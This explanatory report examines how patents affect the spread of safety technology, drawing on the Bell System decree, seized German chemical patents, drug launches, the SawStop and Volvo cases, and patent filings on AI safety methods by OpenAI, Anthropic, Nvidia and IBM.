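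A shortage of good ideas in telecommunications seems an unlikely explanation, because Bell's own patenting in the field showed no sign of slowing. After a later antitrust case broke up the Bell System in 1984, companies unrelated to Bell drove an increase in telecommunications patenting. So free access to a patent may do little for a firm if the patent's owner also controls the customers. The same could happen with a safety tool that only works inside one AI developer's platform. Outside suppliers would gain very little from free access to the developer's patents if it still decided which tools could run on the platform.

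The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion, which probably far overstates what the decree added. The 2017 version gives a nearly identical figure and calls it an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody would have made the new inventions without free access to Bell's patents.

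Bell built on its own patents slightly less after the decree, but the increase at other companies was larger. Its research budget kept growing. However, regulators let Bell earn a set rate of return, so losing its royalties gave it little reason to cut research. A laboratory that depends on licence income might react differently.

### Licensing the transistor, with lessons

In 1947 Bell Labs invented the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier on which modern chips depend. In 1952, four years before the decree, Bell voluntarily began to license its transistor patents to other companies on standard terms. Each company paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, which were 5% of a transistor's selling price at first and 2% from 1953.

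Bell also taught its licensees how to make transistors. In April 1952, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how the device worked and how to manufacture it. Bell published the material in books that became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook". Its managers wanted to avoid antagonising the government during the antitrust case, and some of its engineers hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, took Bell's course. Sony, then a struggling young company, licensed the patents and developed a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

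Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, matched 72 transistor patents with 2,287 patents from other companies, using much the same method as the study of the decree. After licensing began, other companies' citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. As with the decree, the increase came from outside telecommunications.

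Companies that sent people to Bell's symposia increased their citations by 612%, compared with 99% for companies that did not. Teaching probably explains part of this gap, but the companies that attended were also the ones most interested in transistors, or the ones Bell had selected. Since few companies attended, the others produced about two thirds of the additional citations. Even companies that neither attended nor held one of the first licences increased their citations by 112%. Personal teaching therefore seems to have helped a great deal without being essential, at least once Bell had put much of the knowledge into books.

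When the 1956 decree cut the transistor royalty to zero, citations did not rise any further, although they rose 17% for Bell's patents as a whole. Companies could already license the transistor on standard terms, so the decree only removed a modest fee. For Bell's other patents, it also removed the need to negotiate with Bell. Nagler and colleagues conclude that licensing and teaching mattered more than the exact royalty. Their conclusion applies only to low royalties. A royalty of 2% of the selling price would rarely stop a worthwhile project, but a royalty that exceeds the developer's gain, as Alder's did in the earlier example, can.

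The transistor was such an unusual invention that no comparison group can match it well. The most cited patent in the comparison group, RCA's on a television apparatus, had a much narrower range of uses. Nagler and colleagues therefore also compared different companies' citations to the same transistor patents. Citations from outside telecommunications jumped after 1952. Citations rose much less or not at all from telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the market, and from IBM, RCA and General Electric, which already had agreements with Bell.

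Without the licences, companies might have made the same inventions later. Also, because every licence came with training, the study cannot fully separate the effect of the legal permission from that of the teaching. Under the 1956 decree, foreign companies could also use Bell's patents for free but received no technical assistance, and Watzinger and colleagues found a smaller effect on their citations. This may mean that the training mattered, but foreign companies also differed from American ones in other ways.

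### German patents without German chemists

During the First World War, the US government opened many patents to companies that mostly did not know how to use them. German firms had led the world in synthetic chemistry, and they received 70% of the US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 allowed US firms to use enemy-owned patents for the war effort. A week before the armistice in 1918, Congress extended the act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 to 1926, the Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, licensed 727 of them to 326 US firms at below-market rates, granting most of the licences by 1922.

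Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided the affected areas of chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields. They compared the 336 fields in which at least one US firm had licensed a confiscated patent with the rest. After the war, US inventors' annual patents per field rose by 0.151 more in the licensed fields than in the others. The average field had 0.619 patents a year, so this is an increase of nearly 25%. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase in the licensed fields, which is evidence against a general boom in those parts of chemistry.

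The increase became statistically significant in 1927, and the full effect came only after 1931. Since the patent office took two to three years to grant a patent, the strongest growth in applications began around 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after the Chemical Foundation had granted most of the licences.

The firms had permission to make German products but lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and seldom write down. When the chemical company Du Pont first tried to make indigo, a blue dye, the batches came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired both the patents and the production machinery of the German company Bayer but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

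The patents left out important details. The German company BASF held patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. They described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures, but BASF kept secret which catalysts it used and how it prepared them. US firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug by following a confiscated German patent.

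Du Pont's later record suggests that firms learned largely by making the products themselves. Each licence Du Pont held was associated with 0.051 more Du Pont patents a year in the licensed patent's field, compared with 0.014 more for each licence another firm held. The licences may not have caused this difference, because Du Pont may have licensed patents in fields where it already planned to do research.

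The same concern applies to the main result, because US firms chose which German patents to license. They may have picked fields where demand was about to grow, which would make the estimate too high, or fields where they were furthest behind, which would make it too low. Moser and Voena addressed this by using all the patents that firms could have licensed, whether or not they did, and found effects of broadly similar size. But the size of the effect depends on how they assigned patents to fields. When they counted only each patent's primary field, the increase fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, although each additional licence still had a measurable effect.

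Confiscation might also have discouraged German firms from inventing or from patenting in the United States. German inventors obtained 259 US patents in these areas of chemistry in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930, so they had returned by 1930. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, a Cato Institute summary of research by Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser on German patents after the war, describes an increase in patenting that was largest where competition had been weak. However, this was a single wartime seizure, and inventors who expected governments to take their patents regularly might respond differently.

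The training data or settings that make an AI safety method work might be the equivalent of BASF's catalysts. Suppose Alder waived its patent on the three-step filter but kept the harm-scoring model and the thresholds to itself. A competitor with experienced engineers might rebuild them in weeks, while a small company might never get the filter to work. Alder could help the small company more by publishing working code and answering questions than by waiving the patent alone.

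### Does publishing patents pass on enough knowledge?

Patents disclose inventions, which is supposed to help technology spread between firms, though how well this works is uncertain. In some surveys, firms say they leave certain inventions unpatented to avoid disclosing them. But in a study by Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde, reported by Williams, about 85% of US applicants who could have kept their applications unpublished chose to publish them. Graham and Hegde suggest that inventors may benefit from disclosure, for instance because it helps them find buyers.

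Biomedical licensing happened earlier after the 18-month publication rule, which fits that explanation. But a buyer who finds an invention through a published application can also hire the inventor or ask for help, so an earlier deal does not show that the document alone was enough. Williams found that neither of the two studies of the US rule had measured its effect on research spending. Nagler and colleagues cite work by Furman and others as evidence that patents disclose useful information, but add that many observers consider written knowledge insufficient for follow-on work. The German case is an extreme example of that problem, because the licensees could not ask the inventors for help. The inventors also had a strong interest in telling their competitors as little as possible.

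### When patents encourage transfer

A patent makes it safer for an owner to show a method to buyers, but whether the owner licenses it depends partly on what else the owner could do with the invention. Arora and Ceccagnoli (2006) examined this in *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms’ Incentives for Technology Licensing*, using a 1994 survey of industrial research in the United States. About 40% of the firms that patented also licensed their technology, compared with 12% of those that did not.

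Stronger patents encourage licensing by letting the owner charge more for a licence, but discourage it by making it more profitable to be the only seller. The second effect is larger for a company that has the specialised factories, sales staff or other assets needed to bring the invention to market. In the survey, more effective patents went with more licensing only among firms that lacked such assets. Firms that had them patented more but licensed less when patents were more effective.

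If this pattern holds in AI, a patent could help a small safety laboratory with no chatbot, because licensing is its main way to earn money from a method. A large developer with the same patent would have more reason to keep the method for its own products. However, the survey covers a single period long before modern AI, and firms with strong patents may differ from others in ways that also affect licensing.

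Evidence from other countries is mixed. Arora and Ceccagnoli describe a study by Lee Branstetter and others in which stronger foreign patent laws led US multinationals to transfer more technology to their own affiliates, but not to unrelated firms. Transfers to affiliates would not count as diffusion to other developers, because competitors do not get the technology.

The strongest evidence that patents can speed up transfer concerns medicines. New drugs often reach other countries late or not at all. Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its US approval. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman studied when companies launched 642 new drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. They compared countries with different patent rules, and individual countries before and after their rules changed, adjusting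 for income, population and other market features.

Countries that moved from no patents on drug molecules to long-lasting ones cut the delay before drugs launched there by about 55%. Patents on manufacturing processes had a smaller effect, since a competitor can often make the same molecule in another way. Short patents on the molecule had no effect.

The reason is that somebody has to pay to introduce a drug in each country. A company may need to run local trials, obtain approval, set up distribution and inform doctors, and most of these costs would also fall on a generic manufacturer that entered first. In a simplified version of Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman's model, a company earns a profit π in each of the *n* years of protection that remain and nothing once generic competitors arrive. It values each year's profit at a fraction β of the previous year's, and launching costs σ. It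 launches if

π(1 + β + β² + … + βⁿ⁻¹) ≥ σ

Suppose the yearly profit is 10, the discount factor β is 0.9 and launching costs 50. Five years of protection are worth about 41, so the company stays out, but fifteen years are worth about 79, so it launches. This could explain why short patents made no difference. Price controls can also cause delay, because they reduce the yearly profit. Cockburn and colleagues estimate that price controls lengthen the wait by about 25%. The estimate rises to more than 80% when they use instrumental variables to allow for the possibility that countries choose their policies in response to the drug market. This kind of adjustment also increased the estimated benefit of long patents.

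The Bell and drug results are compatible because different firms bore the costs of using the technology. Bell's patents hindered licensees that were willing to spend their own money on transistor radios and other new products. A drug company hesitates to pay for trials and marketing if competitors can then sell the same drug without repeating that expense. A downloadable safety benchmark is closer to the Bell case, because each developer can run it at its own expense. A method is closer to the drug case if a specialist must adapt and test it for every hospital or bank and later suppliers could avoid that expense.

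Even after a drug is launched, few patients may get it, because patents can raise its price. Cockburn and colleagues discuss two studies of prices and sales after launch. In India, patents raised drug prices by only 3 to 6% on average and had little effect on the quantity sold, possibly because the government could control prices. Across 59 countries, patented drugs were modestly more expensive but sold in larger quantities, perhaps because companies with patents spent more to promote them.

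## What happened when safety devices were patented?

Bell's licensees and the drug companies expected customers to pay for their products. A device that only prevents accidents is harder to sell, because most buyers don't expect an accident. The owners of two such devices treated their patents in opposite ways. SawStop, an American company, used its patents on a table saw brake to keep competitors from selling a similar one. The Swedish carmaker Volvo, by its own account, let every other carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free.

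### SawStop's brake

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, looked for a way to stop the blade before it could do serious harm. His system puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. A finger that touches the blade changes the signal and triggers a brake, which jams a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops in less than 5 milliseconds and drops below the table. *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017) describes how Gass tested a prototype on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed only a plaster.

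Adler was a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household products. The CPSC (2001) gave the invention a safety commendation, but Gass tried for several years to license it to the established saw makers without success. In April 2003 he and his partners petitioned the CPSC to require such a system on all table saws. Their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws in November 2004.

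By 2016 Gass had also filed more than 140 patent applications and held more than 100 patents on the technology, according to a letter to SawStop from another commissioner, Feldman (2023). The tool company Stanley Black & Decker later quoted Gass as saying "we've tried to patent everything that we could" to stop competitors from using the technology without a licence.

### The proposed safety rule

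The CPSC began formal work on a rule in 2011 and published proposals in 2017 and 2023. Both would have required a saw to cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe that stood in for a finger and moved towards the spinning blade at 1 metre per second. UL, which writes product safety standards, had put the boundary between simple and complex finger cuts at 4 mm. The CPSC subtracted 0.5 mm for the outer layer of skin, which the probe lacks. At 1 metre per second, a finger travels 1 mm every millisecond, so the saw has roughly 3.5 milliseconds to stop the blade or move it away.

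The rule did not specify how a saw had to achieve this. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) gives test results for two designs. SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm into the probe, and a competing saw from the German company Bosch cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm.

The CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused 49,176 medically treated injuries in 2017, at a cost of $3.97 billion. Pain and suffering made up 69% of the cost. About 9% of the injuries were amputations, which accounted for 55% of the cost. The industry's voluntary standard had required better blade guards since 2010, but injuries had not fallen. Users often remove the guards to see the blade or make certain cuts, and in about 89% of the emergency-room cases in 2017 the guard was not in use.

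A brake adds only $58 to $74 in parts, but manufacturers would also have to redesign and strengthen their saws. The CPSC expected the price of bench saws (small portable table saws) to rise by as much as $285 to $700. It expected the cheapest to more than double, to $400 or more, and total sales of table saws to fall by 17% to 50%.

Even so, the CPSC estimated the rule's net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. This range is somewhat too high on the CPSC's own assumptions, because the agency assumed that the technology would prevent 90% of the harm but, in its final calculation, subtracted costs from the benefit of preventing all of it. Applying the 90% figure gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, so the benefits would still greatly exceed the costs.

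Competition was a bigger worry. Of the 23 firms that supplied table saws to the US market, the CPSC knew of only three that had ever offered this kind of protection, and it said a single supplier dominated the technology. SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900, while other companies' bench saws started at $139. The Power Tool Institute, a trade group that opposed the rule, estimated that its members sold about 80% of all table saws.

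### How SawStop's patents removed a competing saw

Bosch had developed a saw called the REAXX, which also detected contact electrically but used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table. This did not destroy the blade, and each $100 cartridge worked twice. A SawStop owner had to replace a $95 cartridge after every activation, and usually the blade as well.

In July 2015 SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe US patents. It first relied on six patents and later dropped two. In September 2016 an administrative law judge found that Bosch's REAXX saw infringed two of the four remaining patents. Bosch failed to show that any of the patent claims were invalid.

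The U.S. International Trade Commission let this decision stand. Before choosing a remedy, it asked in its *Notice of Commission Determination Not to Review a Final Initial Determination* for evidence on whether SawStop could meet the demand for safer saws if Bosch had to leave the market. On 27 January 2017 it barred the infringing saws from import and ordered Bosch's US subsidiary to stop the infringement. Bosch had avoided two patents, but a competitor has to avoid every valid patent in a portfolio, because infringing just one can be enough to keep its product out of the market.

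The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in February 2018, and the companies settled that August. SawStop then asked the U.S. International Trade Commission to change its orders to allow for a licence it had agreed with Bosch. The commission's *Notice of Commission Determination to Deny a Petition for a Modification Proceeding* explains that the change was unnecessary because the orders already permitted licensed sales.

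Bosch still did not bring the saw back to the United States. Feldman reports that the settlement terms remain secret and that Bosch told the CPSC it had no current plans to return. The licence may have been too expensive or too narrow, or Bosch may have expected too few sales. SawStop's patents took a working safety device off the US market in 2017, but we don't know whether they alone kept it off after 2018.

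The REAXX, the alternative that American buyers lost, cost more than SawStop's equivalent. *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report* (Israel, Baumann and Baxter, 2016) lists the REAXX at $1,499 and SawStop's saw at $1,299 to $1,399. Competition might have lowered both prices over time.

### Patents, cost, demand and liability

Patents do not easily explain why saw makers rejected the brake when Gass tried to license it to them before 2004. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that most companies thought the technology was too expensive and feared liability if it failed. The royalty may have contributed. According to Pro Tool Reviews, SawStop wanted 8% of each saw's retail price, along with other terms that the site calls onerous. Stanley Black & Decker also complained that SawStop based its royalty on the price of the whole saw rather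 than the brake.

An 8% royalty on a $400 saw would be $32. The CPSC's estimates of the other costs of adding the system to a bench saw ranged from $193 to $651, so a free licence would have left most of the extra cost in place. Saw makers also repeatedly voted against adding the technology to UL's voluntary standard, most recently in 2016.

SawStop argued in an antitrust lawsuit that the manufacturers had agreed not to license its technology. A judge dismissed the case, partly because SawStop was still negotiating with three of the manufacturers well after the alleged boycott began, JD Supra reports. An appeals court revived parts of the lawsuit but not the claim that the companies had manipulated the standard, according to McDermott Will & Emery, a law firm that defended one of the manufacturers.

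Weak demand was another obstacle. Adler argues that buyers tend to assume products are safe and underestimate risks they think they can control. He estimates that other people bear about $1 billion of the $4 billion annual injury cost, for example through insurance premiums and taxes. Most of the benefit of a brake therefore goes to the saw's users, yet most table saw buyers chose a model without one. In the example of Alder's filter, by contrast, four fifths of the benefit goes to outsiders.

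After SawStop began making saws, it was the one reluctant to agree to a licence. Stanley Black & Decker says that SawStop refused licences to Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009 because it feared losing sales of its own saws. When the tool maker Grizzly asked for a licence in 2011, Gass replied that any royalties from Grizzly would be less than SawStop could earn by selling the same number of saws itself, according to letters quoted in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024). Grizzly asked again in 2023, and SawStop's chief executive wrote, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future." SawStop's change of position fits Arora and Ceccagnoli's finding that firms that can make and sell a product themselves are less willing to license it.

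In its defence, SawStop says it took the risk of developing a product that the industry had turned down. Gass told Grizzly that SawStop had to protect its business and provide a return for its investors. He put the tooling costs at about $200,000 for SawStop's first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw. SawStop gave the CPSC data on more than 7,000 activations of the brake, none of which involved a severe injury. Investors might never have paid for the first saw if larger companies had been free to copy the brake once SawStop had shown that it would sell.

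This is a plausible argument for some protection, but we cannot tell how much SawStop needed. Bosch solved the same problem with a different design, although it began selling its saw only after SawStop had shown that some woodworkers would pay for one. The competitors' complaint is more convincing for the years after 2009, when several of them wanted licences, than for the early years, when SawStop was looking for licensees.

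### How a safety rule changes what a patent is worth

A safety rule can make a patent much more valuable even if the invention stays the same. Suppose a manufacturer earns $40 on each ordinary saw and would earn $50, before any royalty, on one with a patented brake. While both saws are legal, it will pay a royalty of at most $10. If the government bans the ordinary saw and no other brake is available, the manufacturer earns nothing without a licence, so the ban could raise the royalty it will pay to almost $50.

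Economists call this "hold-up". A competing technology limits how much the patent holder can charge. If the manufacturer could use another brake that cost 15 more per saw, it would pay SawStop no more than 15 per saw. Hold-up could also arise in AI if a law required every chatbot to have an output filter and Alder's patent covered all the practical designs.

Stanley Black & Decker wanted the CPSC to adopt a rule only if SawStop first promised to license its patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Gass had told Grizzly in 2011 that SawStop would offer non-discriminatory licences to everyone if the CPSC adopted a rule. But non-discriminatory terms still allow a patent owner to charge every company the same excessive royalty. In 2019 an executive at TTS, the German group that had bought SawStop two years earlier, said it would not work out a licensing scheme until a rule seemed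 likely enough to justify the effort.

The CPSC had no legal power to license the patents or control prices. It hoped manufacturers would develop alternatives, and it proposed giving them 36 months to comply instead of the usual maximum of 180 days. It pointed to the Austrian company Felder, whose system senses an approaching hand before it touches the blade and uses electromagnets to pull the blade down. Felder offered this system only on a sliding saw that cost more than $25,000, so it was far from a substitute for a $139 bench saw.

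In February 2024 SawStop offered to dedicate one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day the rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said that opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. He added that "our patents have real value", according to *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2024). Because of the 36-month delay, competitors could not have used the patent under this offer until 2027 at the earliest. The offer did not cover SawStop's other patents. When commissioners asked about licensing them, Howard said he knew of none that would hinder competitors.

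On 14 May 2024, less than three months after the offer, SawStop sued Felder for infringing three of those other patents. This mattered for the rule because Felder's technology was one of the few alternatives that could have limited SawStop's royalties. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) called SawStop a "gatekeeper" and warned that the rule would cost consumers substantially more than the CPSC had previously been led to believe. According to *SawStop vs. Felder KG*, a summary by the patent data company Patsnap, the parties settled and the case ended that July.

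In August 2025 the CPSC announced that it would drop the rule, and the Federal Register (2025) published the formal withdrawal on 29 September. Feldman, by then the acting chairman, criticised rules that impose unnecessary costs, reduce consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". SawStop's patents had given opponents an argument against the rule, but it might have failed even without the patents. The Power Tool Institute also objected to its effect on prices, and the CPSC described the withdrawal as part of a fundamental shift under its new leadership.

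### Volvo's seat belt

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a seat belt that crosses the chest and hips and fastens with a single buckle beside the hip. He applied for a US patent in August 1959 and received it in July 1962. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven had received a US patent on an earlier belt with three anchor points in 1955, so Bohlin's patent could cover only his particular arrangement.

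Public records confirm the patent's dates but do not show what Volvo charged for its use. The story that Volvo opened the patent to all carmakers comes largely from the company's own accounts, which later writers tend to repeat. Better evidence would be an announcement from the time, a signed licence, or another carmaker's record of using the design without paying. Volvo may have granted formal licences, publicly promised to let others use the design, or never enforced the patent.

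Even if Volvo offered the design for free from the start, the offer did not lead American carmakers to fit shoulder belts as standard. They generally did so only when a federal safety rule required the belts in the front outer seats of new cars from 1 January 1968, more than five years after the patent was granted and about eleven years before it would expire. The timing suggests that the law did more than the free licence to get shoulder belts into American cars.

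The law didn't require Bohlin's design either, so a carmaker could comply by installing separate lap and shoulder belts. One-piece belts generally didn't reach American cars until the 1974 models, after the government tightened the standard. Many drivers ignored the belts, much as woodworkers removed their blade guards. In the early 1980s fewer than one in six Americans wore a seat belt. Use rose substantially after states began to require it in 1984.

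A free licence could still have made the 1968 standard easier to adopt, since nobody could object that the standard would force carmakers to pay Volvo. But carmakers could use separate belts, so the patent might have been only a minor obstacle even if Volvo had charged for a licence.

### Comparing the two devices

Seat belts and saw brakes differed in other ways, so comparing their outcomes does not show how much Volvo's generosity or SawStop's lawsuits mattered. A seat belt added little to the price of a car, whereas a brake would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws. Volvo could sell cars even if its competitors also had good seat belts, but the brake was SawStop's main advantage over its competitors. The government also required shoulder belts and never required saw brakes. Both stories are well known partly because they are dramatic, and an inventor who licensed a safety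 device for a modest fee would attract much less attention.

The Bosch dispute shows that patents can remove a working safety device from a market. If Volvo's account is accurate, the American experience with seat belts shows that free access to a patent is not enough by itself to get companies to install a safety device. But two cases cannot show how often patents delay safety devices or by how long.

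To estimate that, researchers would need a comparison like the one in the gene study. The expiry of SawStop's patents is a weaker test because its many patents expire at different times, so there is no single date on which saw makers become free to copy the brake. Two had expired by 2023, but Stanley Black & Decker argued that the remaining ones could block competitors for nearly another decade.

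## Are AI safety methods patented?

Few of the patents granted to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, concern safety. In *OpenAI Patents* (2026), the patent research firm GreyB counts 46 granted patents for OpenAI. GreyB also counts 30 for Anthropic. The two companies' combined total, across all their work, is smaller than the more than 100 patents that SawStop's founder held on one safety device by 2016.

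Many other companies patent AI heavily. Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI-related patents in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*, which uses data from the patent analysts IFI Claims. The number of US filings in 2025 varied widely between companies.

| Company | AI-related US patent applications, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
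| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

These figures are probably too low because of the 18-month publication delay. GreyB attributes 56 applications from 2025 to OpenAI, although its count covers every country and technology, including chips. But the delay affects all the companies, so it can't explain why Google filed about 25 times as many applications as OpenAI.

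OpenAI publishes more than it patents. PARAT, a database of companies' AI activity, lists 166 AI research articles by OpenAI from 2015 to 2025, 20 of them on AI safety, and 28 AI-related patent filings. GreyB's broader count of filings is several times higher.

None of these totals separates safety from other work. Patent offices sort inventions by technical type, and the largest class among Google DeepMind's 418 records in IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* is "learning methods". A search by class therefore cannot distinguish a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests from a way of training it to play chess. Finding patents on watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content), guardrails or bias testing requires reading the individual filings.

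### What OpenAI has patented

For *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (PatentVest, 2026), the patent consultancy PatentVest read all of OpenAI's published filings and found 69 patent families in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself and acquired the other 20 with two start-ups, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. Most of OpenAI's own filings cover features that users can see, such as editing a document with ChatGPT or generating a video. PatentVest found no patent on the design of the underlying models, on their initial training or on alignment methods, which developers use to make a model behave as intended.

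Patent records contradict the last finding in at least one case. IPqwery's *Openai Opco, LLC*, a list of the company's filings, includes a 2025 invention called "Deliberative alignment of language models to comply with policies". OpenAI had announced a method of that name in *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) on 20 December 2024. OpenAI used the method to teach its o-series reasoning models the text of written safety rules and train them to reason about those rules before answering, so this is alignment training in the ordinary sense.

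PatentVest may have missed the filing because of the publication delay. If OpenAI first applied in December 2024, the patent office would have published the application around June 2026, only weeks before PatentVest finished its analysis. If OpenAI first applied in 2025, it would have needed the US grace period, and its own announcement would count as prior art in Europe. IPqwery lists only the title and year, so it is unclear what the claims would cover or whether the office has allowed them.

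PatentVest also read mainly the specifications, not the claims, and at least one granted claim includes an alignment step. The 2024 post *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* on IPKat, an intellectual property law blog, reproduces a claim on generating and editing text. The claimed method starts with an empty prompt, generates text from a user's instructions and revises it when the user gives new ones. It then uses machine learning to align the model, drawing on the text that the model has produced. The claim doesn't give OpenAI control over alignment training in general, because it doesn't cover a competitor that aligns its model but doesn't offer this kind of editing.

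Other OpenAI filings describe products that include safety features. One application covers software that lets a model operate a user's computer. According to PatentVest, it includes a check that reads the model's account of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. A granted patent on custom chatbots describes a second model that checks each new chatbot against OpenAI's policies before release.

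### The moderation paper and the patent application

The clearest overlap between a published safety technique and a patent filing is in content moderation. In August 2022, OpenAI staff published a paper on training a classifier to detect text that is hateful, sexual, violent or about self-harm. Some of this material is rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample contains few useful examples. The researchers used active learning, in which the system selects the examples most useful for training, people label them, and engineers retrain the classifier. The researchers also checked the quality of the labels and tried to stop the classifier from relying on accidental features of its training examples.

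OpenAI made much of this work available to others. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced an online service that developers can use to check text, along with the paper and a dataset for testing other classifiers.

OpenAI also applied for a US patent on content classification (US2024362421A1). According to PatentVest, the application describes a classifier for the same kinds of material, built by repeatedly cleaning the training data and retraining until the results stabilise. It also includes a way to detect when a classifier relies too heavily on a single loaded word. All of this is close to what the paper described.

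The application's number shows roughly when OpenAI filed it. Gillham's *OpenAI Patent List* shows that the patent office published application 2024/0249186 on 25 July 2024. The office numbers its publications in order through the year, so it published 2024/0362421 later, probably around the end of October if the pace was steady. Counting back 18 months gives a first filing in about April 2023. Even if the pace varied, the office published the application between late July and December 2024, which implies a first filing between late January and June 2023.

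OpenAI therefore probably filed about eight months after publishing the paper. The application needed the US grace period, and in Europe the paper would have ruled out a patent on anything it disclosed. PatentVest lists only a US filing for this invention.

PatentVest's description comes from the specification and may be broader than the claims. In July 2026, PatentVest listed the filing as an application, not a granted patent, so the claims can still change. Active learning is much older than OpenAI, so a claim to active learning in general should fail. A narrower claim to a particular sequence of cleaning, retraining and testing might succeed, but other developers could avoid it more easily.

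A developer who read the paper in September 2022 could not have known that OpenAI would seek a patent, and would have had to wait about two years to see the application. The delay matters more because the technique remained in use. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, from June 2026, describes a newer classifier whose training still relies on active learning and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details. A patent with an April 2023 filing date could last until 2043.

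OpenAI has a granted patent, US12387007B2, on removing personal data from text. The patented method uses a large "teacher" model to learn distinctions that depend on context, such as the difference between a name in a news story and a name in a medical record. A smaller "student" model learns from the teacher and does the redaction with less computation. The patent office probably granted the patent on 12 August 2025, because it granted an Anthropic patent with a number only 29 higher that day.

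In April 2026 OpenAI released a tool for the same task, including the trained model itself. *Privacy filter* (2026) reports that the model masks eight kinds of information, including names, addresses and account numbers, and was released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. So a patent has not stopped OpenAI from giving away a tool for this purpose. But a licence to use OpenAI's software doesn't necessarily cover a competitor that writes its own software and follows the patented steps.

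### Filings by other companies

Nvidia, the chipmaker, has sought a much broader right over safety training. In June 2022 it applied for a patent on a method that prompts a language model to produce restricted text, adds that text to the training data as negative examples, and adjusts the model to make such text less likely. Developers who provoke harmful answers and then train against them do something similar. But Prosecution Insights' *Neural Network-Based Language Restriction*, which reproduces the patent office's correspondence, shows that the examiner was still rejecting all 30 claims in 2026 as both abstract and obvious.

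In October 2023, IBM applied for a patent on a form of red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a system misbehave. According to Prosecution Insights' *Model Emergent Capability Analysis*, IBM's system generates many prompts, gives them to a model and sorts the answers by the kind of task the model performed. If this reveals an ability that doesn't fit the model's purpose, the developer adjusts the model so that only certain users can access that ability. One version trains a second AI system to search for prompts, and rewards it more for prompts that reveal a new kind of task. In 2026, the examiner rejected the claims as obvious, but IBM can amend them again.

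Some guardrails are already patented. US patent 12,111,926 concerns software that sits between users and a generative AI model and looks for malicious prompts. Prosecution Insights records a later application for a broader version of the same method. The examiner rejected it under the rule against double patenting, which bars an owner from getting a second patent on essentially the same invention. An owner can often overcome this objection by agreeing that both patents will expire together, so the owner of a narrow guardrail patent may later get a broader one.

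Google has applied for a patent on removing personal data from a user's query before it reaches a model, as The Daily Upside's *Google Patent Keeps Your Data Under Wraps* reports. OpenAI's patent on personal data addresses a similar problem. Google DeepMind has also filed international patent applications on fine-tuning models with rewards, including one on combining several objectives. Developers use such methods both to align models and to make them more capable, so it is debatable whether these are safety patents.

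Anthropic owns patents on methods for detecting adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model), training a question-answering system to resist them, and reducing statistical bias. It probably didn't invent any of these methods. PatentVest concludes that Anthropic bought nearly all of its patent families. It found IBM's name in the patent records for the oldest ones, some of which predate Anthropic's founding in 2021. A developer's patents can therefore be a poor guide to its own safety research.

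Nobody seems to have used OpenAI's safety patents in court. Lumenci's *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* lists no lawsuits over any of OpenAI's patents as of September 2025, and PatentVest found none that OpenAI had started by July 2026. Nvidia and IBM cannot sue over applications that the patent office has not granted. But court records do not show private demands for royalties, and a small company might pay or drop a feature without a lawsuit.

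The Stanford NPE Litigation Database lists a 2025 patent case against OpenAI in Delaware, *Yonce v. OpenAI*. The entry doesn't identify the technology, so the case is not evidence that anyone has enforced a patent on a safety method.

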